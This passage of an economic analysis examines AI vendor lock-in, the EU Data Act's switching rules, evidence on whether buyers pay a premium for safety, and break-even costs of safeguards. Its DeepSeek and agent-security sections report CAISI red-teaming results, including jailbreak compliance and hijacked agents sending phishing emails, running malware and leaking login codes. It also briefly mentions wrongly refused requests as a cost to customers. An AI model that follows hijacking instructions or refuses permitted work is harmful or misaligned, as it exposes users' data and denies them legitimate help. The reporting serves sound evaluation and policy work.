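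A company with several AI vendors may still not be ready to leave any of them. In IBM's survey, 45% of executives said their company mainly used two or three AI vendors, and 28% said it used at least four. But a deliberate plan to reduce risk and keep options open ranked last among the reasons for using several. IDM reports that 69% of executives cited separate decisions by business units, and the same share cited the needs of different regions. A company whose marketing department uses ChatGPT and whose legal department uses Claude, for example, may not have tested a replacement for either.

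In the IBM survey, 72% of executives said they would accept a 20% increase in cost to keep several vendors if this made their company more flexible. For the company in the earlier example, which spent $1.2 million a year, that increase would be $240,000 a year. Moving its work on customer records cost $30,000 with a second supplier ready and $200,000 without one, because the company first needed a new contract and a full security review. The one-time saving of $170,000 is less than a single year's extra cost, so bargaining power alone might not justify the expense. Protection against outages could make up the difference, since 81% of the executives said that losing their main vendor for a week would do severe or critical damage. However, the executives weren't committing any money when they answered the survey, and a finance director might not agree to the increase.

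### EU rules on switching

The EU's Data Act removes some of the costs of leaving a cloud supplier. It gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch. Since January 2024, providers have had to limit switching charges to their own costs, according to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026). From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for switching at all, including for moving the customer's data out. Some providers dropped their exit fees well before that deadline, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

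The Act also limits how long a provider can take to complete its part of the move. After the customer's notice period of up to two months, the provider normally has 30 days. It can take up to seven months if it proves that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer can also ask for longer. The law firm Heuking (2026) considers 30 days realistic for simple services but not for complex ones.

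It is not settled whether these rules cover AI models. The Act applies to services that give customers on-demand access to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources, whatever the seller calls them. Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model sold to businesses through an API fits this description, because customers pay by the token, set up the service themselves and can use as much as they need. Gauci sees an even stronger case for Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which run on clouds that the Act already covers. An ordinary consumer chatbot probably falls outside the Act, since the user is buying answers rather than computing. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

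Even if the Act applies, a ban on exit fees would save most AI customers very little. Suppose a company has ten million stored conversations of 20 kilobytes each, and its supplier charges 10 cents per gigabyte to move data out. Moving all 200 gigabytes would cost $20.

The right to take data to a new supplier is more useful. Providers have to export a customer's inputs, outputs and related records in a common machine-readable format, which would help with stored context. But they can hold back their own trade secrets and intellectual property, and the Act gives customers no general right to a model's weights. A company that has fine-tuned a closed model could probably take its training examples to a new supplier, but not the fine-tuned model. The Commission also says the old supplier has no duty to help rebuild the customer's service elsewhere, so the customer still has to rewrite prompts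 and test agents.

Contracts can still make leaving expensive. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that customers may end a contract before the agreed minimum period is over, but the provider may charge an early termination penalty if it disclosed this before the contract was signed. For example, a company that had committed to spend $1.2 million over a year could leave after four months, but a penalty close to the remaining $800,000 could deter it. Taylor Wessing notes that the Act has no detailed rules on how switching affects payment arrangements such as discounts for committing to two or three years.

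The rules give less help to customers who want to use two suppliers at once. After January 2027, providers may still charge them the cost of moving data between services, because the data may flow constantly instead of leaving once. This makes a complete exit cheaper than a partial one, although a customer that moves only part of its work is in a better position to keep complaining. However, Article 23 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services*, requires providers to remove commercial and contractual obstacles to using several suppliers at the same time. A customer might use this to challenge a discount that depends on giving one developer a set share of its AI budget.

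In June 2026 the European Commission said that Amazon and Microsoft should count as "gatekeepers" for their cloud services, a status that brings extra duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act. It said both companies "appear to benefit from lock-in effects and high switching costs", according to CIO Dive.

The Data Act may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on a package of changes to EU digital law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the package would amend the Data Act and that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, a month after the ban on switching charges takes effect.

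## Whether buyers pay more for safety

The freedom to change supplier helps a careful developer only if some customers value safety enough to pay for it. A safety premium is the extra price a buyer accepts for a safer but equally useful model. Purchases are the best evidence of one because buyers spend real money. But a company that buys Claude gets its coding ability, speed and safeguards together, and the bill does not show how much it paid for each. Experiments can separate safety from a model's other features, although the sums are small or imaginary. Survey answers are the weakest evidence, since respondents can call safety important without paying for it.

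### Why high prices are not a safety premium

Customers who pay more for closed models may want safety, but they may also want support, a familiar name or abilities that benchmarks don't measure. To isolate a safety premium, an economist would need to compare two models that differed only in safety.

The most expensive models seem to behave somewhat better. *Lumen-bench* (2026) measured how often models that can operate other software take harmful actions, and grouped the models by price. The six models in the most expensive group had the lowest median rate. But the rate did not fall steadily as prices rose, and models within a group differed widely, so a buyer cannot infer a model's safety from its price. *Lumen-bench* also warns that price does not measure what a developer invested in alignment.

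Meta's discount for customers who let it use their data comes closer to putting a separate price on one kind of protection. A company that sends a billion input tokens a month to Muse Spark 1.2 pays an extra $1,150 a month to stop Meta from using its data. A company that chooses to pay this values the privacy at $1,150 a month or more, but some companies have no real choice because they have promised their own customers not to share data. The share of customers who pay the full price would be good evidence of demand for safety that protects the buyer.

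Misuse safeguards are harder to price this way. If a developer also sold a cheaper version of a model without them, criminals would buy that version, and customers who paid extra for the safeguards would get little benefit.

### Experiments on privacy

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people recruited online earned coins, each worth two cents in real money. Participants could choose a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins or an AI-personalised one worth 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller and raise a later price by 30 coins. Some knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group risked the same 30 coins through a random surcharge instead of a leak.

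Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins (worth up to 60 cents) for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak in a second round. A computer drew a random price in the same range, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Bidding low could not reduce the price, so participants had no reason to bid less than the label was worth to them.

Participants who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins, or about 35 cents, compared with 13.6 coins among those who hadn't used it. A 30% chance of losing 30 coins is an expected loss of nine coins, yet AI users who knew the odds bid 17.3. No one had a financial reason to bid more than 15, because anyone could avoid the risk by taking the standard basket and giving up 15 coins. Erlei and colleagues interpret these bids as a strong preference for certainty. Some participants may also have misunderstood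 the bidding.

The comparison group bid about as much to avoid an ordinary surcharge, so the bids do not show that people paid extra for privacy itself. Privacy made a difference only after a leak, when participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins. Those who had to pay the surcharge hardly changed theirs. Erlei and colleagues also cite earlier field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay a little more for a more private option.

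Larger sums appear in a choice experiment, in which people choose between invented products that differ in several ways at once. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) argues that this method is more reliable than others based on what people say they want, because people must weigh one feature against another. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) gave 1,999 American users of AI assistants six choices each. Each time, they could pick one of two imaginary plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in their rules on human review, training and sponsored answers.

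Zou converted the choices into dollars by comparing each feature's effect with that of price. Removing human review made people about 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra dollar a month made them about one point less likely. Human review therefore deterred people as much as a price increase of about $11 a month.

| What the plan promises | Average value per month | For tasks that are not sensitive | For highly sensitive tasks |
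|---|---|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | little different | little different |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

These values are probably higher than what people would really pay, because no one had to pay them. The calculation also leaves out the choices in which people rejected both plans. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, so many could not have known whether they needed such a plan.

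The dislike of human review could make third parties less safe, because a developer that investigates suspicious users sometimes needs staff to read what those users wrote. Zou's respondents were not told about this purpose, and some might have accepted review that helped catch criminals. If they would still have objected, a developer could charge more for promising no human review, even though this would make misuse harder to detect.

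Even some existing subscribers would resist a general price rise. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose 25% with no improvement. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one and 20% would switch to a competitor. The rest would stop using AI tools.

None of these studies offered people a safeguard that mainly protects others, and none tested companies choosing a model for their business. Methods for such studies exist. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, had participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four assistants. The researchers chose one assistant at random and sold access at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. The same procedure could be used to compare bids for two assistants that were identical except that one developer paid for independent tests of whether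 its model helps people make biological weapons.

### What companies tell surveys

Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* contains the survey result most favourable to safety. Menlo, a venture capital firm, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at US companies with at least 50 employees. Asked why they moved to a new language model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities.

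These figures add up to far more than 100%, so respondents could give several reasons. A company that switched to a safer and cheaper model would count under both safety and price, even though it paid no premium. With 600 respondents, each figure could be off by about four percentage points, which is more than the gap between safety and price. The margin of error would be larger if only companies that had changed models answered.

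The survey also combined security with safety, so a bank worried about leaked customer records and a charity worried about bioweapons would have given the same answer. The bank's worry is much more common among IT departments, whose job is to protect their employer's systems. The 46% therefore probably reflects mostly concern about safety that protects the buyer.

Menlo discloses in the report that it has invested in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety. That does not make the survey wrong, but Menlo benefits if investors and customers believe that safety wins business. Menlo itself attributes Anthropic's gains more to ability than to safety. Anthropic's market share doubled to 24% as some companies switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Menlo says happened when Claude became the best model available.

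A year later, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and concluded that companies switch models for performance rather than price. Only 11% had changed vendor in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. Respondents also differ in what they mean by security. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reported in March 2024 that companies chose open-weight models mainly for customisation and for control, including the security of their own data, and that cost mattered much less. A company concerned about data security may leave a careful closed developer to run an open model on its own computers.

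Trust seems to affect whether individuals are willing to pay for AI more than it affects how much they would pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents for work and everyday life, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee. Among those willing to pay something, trust had no clear effect on the amount. A reputation for safety might therefore bring a developer more customers without letting it charge each one more. But the survey measured trust in AI generally, and a person who trusts all developers has no reason to choose the safest.

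### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

Buyers can respond to safety only if they know which models are less safe. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave them unusually clear information. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When tested with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

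CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack agents. Agents using the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow the attackers' instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that an earlier DeepSeek model tried to send users' two-factor login codes to attackers in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

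Buyers have a direct reason to care about the hijacking results, because their own data and accounts are at risk. Jailbreaks mostly harm other people, such as the victims of a phishing campaign that a criminal wrote with the model's help, but a company might still worry about them if strangers could make its chatbot say something embarrassing.

CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. These downloads took place before CAISI published its findings, so they do not show that buyers ignored them. The starting point was also low, because DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, only that January. Downloads are also free, and they do not measure how much a model is used, since a student may download one out of curiosity and a company may download it once to answer millions of requests.

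Sales after the report would be better evidence, but DeepSeek more than halved its prices the same month. If sales rose, many customers could have cared about the security results but found the lower price more attractive. Wider interest in Chinese models continued. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), people had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. But CAISI's report was about DeepSeek, and a company that read it might have chosen Qwen as a result.

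Buyers who avoided DeepSeek in 2025 did not necessarily pay more for safety. One American model, which Ticong identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, so a company could get better protection against hijacking and a lower bill.

The comparison had changed by 2026. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI evaluated ability and cost but did not repeat the security tests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards against misuse were still weak. A company that chose the American model for its safeguards would now often pay more, so its purchase would be stronger evidence that buyers will pay more for safety than one made in 2025.

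Some buyers see weak safeguards as an advantage. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* advertises that the August version of the model refused none of 840 security tasks and cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model in the test. Fireworks sells access to DeepSeek's models, so this is marketing, but sellers advertise what they think customers want. A security team looking for flaws in its own software loses time whenever a model refuses to help, so it might pay extra for fewer safeguards.

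### Bans on DeepSeek

Some buyers refuse to use DeepSeek at any price. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using them (SecurityWeek, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026). The ban does not cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

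The government's reasons mainly concern its own security. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, reports that officials cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the chance that the Chinese government could obtain sensitive data. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, adds that they cited the risk of malware. CAISI's 2025 evaluation could not have tested the data risk, because its staff ran downloaded copies of the models instead of using DeepSeek's servers. Buyers therefore learn about largely different risks from the ban and the evaluation.

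Companies can make the same distinction. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, because of concerns about data reaching China and propaganda in the app's answers. But Microsoft had been selling DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers since January. A customer that runs the model in an American data centre keeps its data off DeepSeek's servers, but the model may be just as easy to hijack there.

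In Menlo's 2025 survey, DeepSeek had only 1% of business use. Menlo mentions businesses' reluctance to use APIs from Chinese companies, but it also quotes a respondent who tried DeepSeek and found it could not keep up with closed models. Either concern about China or a preference for better models could explain the low figure.

These bans show that organisations will give up a cheap product to protect their own data, but the bans put little pressure on DeepSeek to prevent misuse by others. If DeepSeek stopped its models from helping criminals but kept its servers in China, American agencies would still have the same reasons to exclude it. An American developer with safeguards as weak as DeepSeek's current ones would not face a ban on these grounds.

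### Safety that buyers cannot see

Buyers who would pay for a safer model still need to recognise one. The economist George Akerlof explained this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Sellers know whether their cars are good or bad ("lemons"), but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price reflects the average quality and is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep their cars instead. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market. In an extreme case, no one sells any cars, although many buyers and sellers would have gained from a sale.

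The same argument applies to a supplier that protects customers from leaks and hijacking. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the protection costs the supplier $40,000 a year per customer and is worth $60,000 to the customer. If customers could tell which suppliers provide it, they would pay somewhere between those amounts, and both sides would gain. Otherwise, the most they will pay is $60,000 multiplied by the chance that a given supplier provides it.

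| Share of suppliers that provide the protection | Most a customer will pay for it | Gain or loss for a careful supplier | Gain for a careless supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $48,000 | $8,000 gain | $48,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $10,000 loss | $30,000 |
| 20% | $12,000 | $28,000 loss | $12,000 |

Once fewer than two thirds of suppliers provide the protection, the careful ones lose money. Suppliers can have a reason to drop it before then, because an AI developer, unlike the owner of a used car, can change the quality of what it sells. In the first row, a careful supplier could earn another $40,000 by quietly dropping the protection. If they all did, customers would stop paying extra, and everyone would be worse off than if customers had been able to see the protection.

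Erlei and colleagues make a similar argument about privacy. Customers cannot tell which companies handle data safely, so they cannot reward those companies, and the others have no price incentive to improve. This could explain part of the gap between how much people say they value privacy and how little they pay for it. When safety is hard to see, a low safety premium does not prove that buyers are indifferent to it.

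Reputation solves some of the problem. Zou found that 41% of people who knew about Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. People may learn to trust a model by using it, or those who already trust it may be more likely to start using it. But customers learn from ordinary use mostly about what they can see, such as wrong answers, and not about how well a developer tests for rare attacks or how carefully it looks for criminals among its other users.

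Composer 2 showed that buyers may not even know which model a product contains.

### Certificates, insurance and published tests

Akerlof discussed several remedies, including guarantees and licensing. A guarantee works because it is more expensive for a careless seller. Suppose a developer promises to pay a customer $200,000 if attackers hijack its model and steal customer records. If the yearly chance of this is 2% for a careful developer and 20% for a careless one, the promise costs the careful developer an expected $4,000 a year and the careless one $40,000. The careful developer can therefore make an offer that would be expensive for the careless one to copy. But the two sides would need a way to agree on what caused a leak, and few developers would promise to cover harm to everyone outside the contract.

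An independent organisation can inspect a model and certify it so that each buyer does not have to inspect it themselves. Erlei and colleagues' experiment suggests that people would pay for a certificate, but the label in the experiment was always accurate. Real labels are less reliable. Erlei and colleagues cite research that found discrepancies between the privacy labels in Apple's app store and companies' actual policies. A certificate for an AI model would also become outdated when the developer released a new version. If developers pay the certifier, it may be reluctant to fail them for fear of losing their business.

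An insurer has a stronger reason to be accurate, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose it charges a company $50,000 a year to insure against losses from hijacked agents, or $20,000 if the company uses a model that did well in security tests. The company saves $30,000 a year by choosing the safer model, even if no one there understands the tests. Without that discount, insurance could weaken demand for safer models, because a fully insured company has less reason to care which model it uses.

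Insurers usually set prices from past claims, which are little guide to new models or untried attacks. They could use test results instead if those results were trustworthy. A policy covers the insured company's own losses and perhaps the damages it owes to others. If no one is legally liable for a harm, the insurer has no reason to charge more for it. A catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer could pay.

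Published tests are the remedy with the best evidence so far. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Participants successfully attacked every model at least once, but some models were much more resistant than others. The most capable models were not always the most secure, so a buyer who looked only at capability scores could choose a less secure model.

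Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. This suggests that the models differ in their general resistance to hijacking, and not just in their luck with particular attacks. Test results still go out of date quickly, because attackers keep looking for new methods. Developers can also train a model to block the published attacks without making it much more secure against others.

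A developer that publishes an imperfect safety record might keep more customers than one that publishes nothing. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, the threat of a leak did not reduce use of the AI when participants knew that the chance was 30%. But 34% of those sharing sensitive personal details used it when they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, compared with 56% of those who faced only a surcharge.

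Tests help third-party safety only if buyers look at the relevant results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a model's safety for buyers can differ from its safety for third parties. None of the public attacks CAISI tried hijacked this Chinese open-weight model, and it resisted new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American models. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks. A company that wanted protection from hijacking could reasonably choose GLM-5.2, and Z.ai would then earn a reputation for security without having to improve its biology safeguards.

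*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of another Chinese model did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. This is useful to governments and to companies that care about misuse, but an ordinary buyer learns little from it about the risk to its own records.

### What ethical coffee suggests about business buyers

Experiments on ethical products show that shoppers sometimes pay more to help strangers. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, put Fair Trade labels on coffee in a US grocery chain. Fair Trade certification promises farmers better terms but does not improve the coffee's taste. Sales of the two most popular coffees were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label than with a label that had no ethical message.

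The researchers then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive one held steady after an 8% increase. Sales of the cheaper one fell 30% after a 9% increase, cutting its revenue by about 24%. If AI customers behaved similarly, a developer could add the cost of third-party safety to the price of its best models more easily than to that of its cheapest ones, whose buyers are looking for a bargain.

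This evidence is stronger than a survey because shoppers spent their own money and did not know they were in an experiment. But an independent label tells Fair Trade buyers what they are paying for, and each bag they buy sends some extra money to farmers. AI buyers usually have no such label, and one business customer's extra payment to a careful AI developer may change nothing, so that customer might reasonably give the money to a safety charity instead.

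Business buyers also spend other people's money. A shopper can pay an extra dollar for coffee because it feels right, but a purchasing manager who pays an extra $100,000 for an AI model has to justify it to a finance director. If the benefit goes to strangers, the manager has to argue that the purchase also helps the company, for instance by attracting staff or satisfying a large customer. Many companies buy Fair Trade coffee for their offices, but it costs little and everyone who drinks it can see the label. A travel company's customers, by contrast, rarely know which model answers their questions.

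In other respects, businesses are better placed than shoppers to pay for safety. They can employ security specialists, read long test reports and ask a developer for evidence before signing a contract. Regulators can fine them for losing customer data, so they have more reason than most shoppers to pay for protection. These advantages apply mainly to safety that protects the buyer. Universities, charities and public agencies may be the buyers most like Fair Trade shoppers when the safety protects third parties, because their purpose already includes helping people outside the organisation.

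## How much business concerned buyers would have to move

A safeguard that mainly protects people other than the buyer could be profitable even if most buyers would not pay extra for it. The minority who would pay extra would have to bring the developer at least as much business as the safeguard drives away.

### The break-even point

Suppose a developer sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, and each million costs $4 to serve. Its revenue is $1 billion and its gross profit is $600 million. It then adds a safeguard that costs 50 cents per million tokens, or 5% of the old price, and raises the price to $10.50 to cover it. The developer still earns $6 per million tokens, but sells fewer of them. If ε is the price elasticity, the share of volume it loses is

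1 − 1.05^(−ε).

With an elasticity of 1.1, volume and gross profit both fall by about 5.2%, which is about $31 million of gross profit. With an elasticity of 1.9, both fall by about 8.9%, or about $53 million of gross profit. Both elasticities come from OpenRouter, whose customers are unusually sensitive to price, so these figures are an illustration and not a forecast for any developer.

The safeguard would keep some concerned buyers who would otherwise leave, and attract others. The developer breaks even if these two groups together bring in business equal to 5.2% of its original volume, or 8.9% at the higher elasticity. Customers who approve of the safeguard but would have stayed without it do not count towards this total.

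The developer could instead keep its price at $10 and absorb the cost. It would then earn $5.50 per million tokens, and its gross profit would fall by 8.3%. That is worse than raising the price if the elasticity is 1.1, but slightly better if it is 1.9.

Some safety work costs the same no matter how many tokens the developer sells. A testing programme that costs $30 million a year takes 5% of this developer's gross profit, so concerned buyers would have to account for 5% of its volume. If the developer earned $2 per million tokens, the same programme would take 15% of gross profit.

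### Changing the assumptions

A safeguard that also improves the product needs less support from concerned buyers. If better resistance to hijacking is worth 3% of the price to every customer, the 5% price rise feels like about 2%. A safeguard that annoys customers needs more support. If wrongly refused requests reduce the product's value to every customer by 3% of the price, the rise feels like 8%.

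| Effect of the safeguard on ordinary customers | Volume to make up, elasticity 1.1 | Volume to make up, elasticity 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 3% of the price to them | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| No effect | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| Costs them the equivalent of 3% of the price | 8.1% | 13.6% |

If every rival adds the same safeguard and raises its price by 5%, the developer loses only the work that customers stop doing altogether. With an illustrative market-wide elasticity of 0.5, each developer would lose about 2.4% of its volume. But concerned buyers would no longer have a reason to prefer one developer over another, so they could do little to make up the loss.

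According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals but won't slow development alone. That fits this calculation, since accepting evaluators would probably lose Anthropic much less business than a delay would.

A delay doesn't change a developer's profit per token, but by Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a developer loses about a fifth of its share when it falls a month further behind. If one release is a month late and the next is on time, the developer loses about a fifth of one month's volume, or 1.7% of a year's. If every release is a month late, it loses about a fifth of its volume all year, and concerned buyers would have to make up that 20%. A single delay may reduce the year's profit by more than 1.7% if the developer loses some of the most profitable months of a model's life.

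Enforcing rules against misuse can also mean turning away paying customers. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that much of it came from rivals training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice Anthropic has its own commercial reasons to stop. If Anthropic cut off all these customers, concerned buyers would need to bring in about as much business as in the original 5% example.

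### Who could move that much

Anthropic's filings make it possible to estimate which customers could reach the break-even point. Sacra's 2026 profile of Anthropic cites third-quarter revenue of just under $17 billion from the amended filing. Of that revenue, 5.2% would be about $880 million a quarter and 8.9% about $1.5 billion. The table treats shares of revenue as shares of volume. Its groups overlap, and its figures cover slightly different periods.

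| Customers | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Spending they would have to move to reach 5.2% | To reach 8.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest | 21% | 25% | 42% |
| 11,900 that spend at least $100,000 a year | 74% | 7% | 12% |
| About 40 million smaller customers | 26% | 20% | 34% |
| Those buying through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Nearly 50% | About 10% | About 18% |

Anthropic's five largest customers could together reach the lower figure by moving a quarter of their work. None could easily do so alone, because each provided only about 4% of third-quarter revenue on average. Anthropic depended more on individual customers in 2025, when two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue, according to a Reuters report relayed in 量子位's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026). Either could have reached the lower figure by moving less than half of its work.

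Some investors guessed that those two customers were the coding companies Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both offer models from several developers, so they can move work between them more easily than most companies can. But their users often choose the model, and a coding company that puts a safer model first may lose users who prefer a faster or cheaper one.

Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, recently moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook moved to protect its own business rather than because of price or quality, so its decision is weak evidence about whether companies would do the same to protect strangers.

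Amazon, Google and Microsoft could shift a tenth of the Claude business that passes through their marketplaces by changing which models they recommend or list first. But they also compete with Anthropic and supply its computing power, so their reasons for moving customers might have little to do with safety.

The cost is unlikely to stop the largest companies. Fried reports that half the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these payments made up less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. A 5% price rise would cost them less than $5 for every $100,000 of total expenses.

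Growth also makes it harder for a developer to notice lost business. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. At that pace, a developer that lost 5.2% of its business would return to its previous revenue in about two weeks, and one that lost 8.9% in about three. Its revenue would still be lower than if the customers had stayed, but its managers might not see a decline in the monthly figures.

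### Joint purchasing standards

Companies could have more influence by agreeing on what they require from developers. An independent body could write a standard requiring developers, for example, to publish outside tests of their safeguards against biological weapons. Companies would then pledge to buy only from developers that met the standard, and the pledge would take effect once enough companies had signed.

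Anthropic's 11,900 larger customers spend an average of about $2.2 million a year. Reaching the 5.2% figure would take about 840 average customers willing to move all their work, or about 3,300 willing to move a quarter of it. If these customers agreed on their demands, Anthropic would get one clear list instead of hundreds.

Companies could still benefit without joining, and a 5% price rise would cost an average member about $110,000 a year. Many companies would therefore join only if they cared about the public benefit or an important customer required it. Governments are better placed to start such a group, because they are supposed to protect the public and already buy on behalf of many agencies.

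Green electronics offer a precedent. The US federal government and many local governments came to require that most or all of the computers they bought be listed on EPEAT, a register of computers that meet environmental standards. In July 2012 Apple withdrew its computers from the register. San Francisco officials said city departments would stop buying Macs, and within days Apple called the withdrawal a mistake and reversed it. The city bought few Macs, but other public buyers used the same standard, and the dispute brought Apple bad publicity.

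Competition law limits how far buyers can coordinate. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets a similar rule. Neither bans joint purchasing as such. In 1985 the US Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, partly because such cooperatives can make their members more efficient. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to be a problem if the members together have no more than 15% of the market where they buy and no more than 15% of the markets where they sell.

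A group that accounted for 5% to 9% of one developer's sales could easily stay under 15% of the market for AI models. The limit on selling is harder to meet, because if most of a country's large banks joined, they would have far more than 15% of its banking market. A regulator might also worry that the banks were using the group to coordinate in other ways. A group with members from many industries would carry less risk.

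Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. That is close to the argument that price competition makes AI less safe. Companies can also misuse a safety standard to exclude competitors. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring who had packed a standards meeting to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used fire-safety code.

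The safest arrangement is therefore an open standard that any developer can meet, with no discussion of prices and no penalty for companies that ignore it. Each buyer would decide for itself whether to require the standard. This would weaken the standard, because a buyer could praise it in public and still choose the cheapest model. A binding pledge would put more pressure on developers, but lawyers would have to examine it much more closely as an agreement not to buy from certain sellers.

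### When developers have more customers than computers

The break-even calculation assumes that a developer loses sales when customers leave, but a developer that is short of computing power may lose very little. In Morningstar's interview on Anthropic's share sale, Rolfes explains that such a developer has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive capacity. In each case, a departing customer is easier to replace.

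Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a month and normally costs $40,000 to serve.

| Developer's position | What happens when the customer leaves | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| It has idle computers that it has already paid for | It saves nothing | $100,000 |
| It can adjust its computing purchases to demand | It saves $40,000 | $60,000 |
| It serves the extra work with short-term capacity costing $70,000 | It saves $70,000 | $30,000 |
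| It is turning away customers who would pay the same price | Another customer takes the capacity | None |

Anthropic was partly in the third position in late 2026. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If customers had left, Anthropic could have cut some of its most expensive computing first.

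It could also have used the capacity for something else. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Customers who leave because they think a developer is moving too fast might therefore free up computers to train its next model, although they would also reduce the revenue that pays for training.

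A shortage can also make safeguards easier to pay for. Suppose customers want 120 trillion tokens but the developer can supply only 100 trillion. A 5% price rise would reduce demand to about 114 trillion with an elasticity of 1.1, or 109 trillion with 1.9, so the developer would still sell everything it could produce. But it could have raised the price without adding the safeguard and kept the extra money. If the safeguard used 5% more computing per token, supply would also fall to about 95 trillion tokens.

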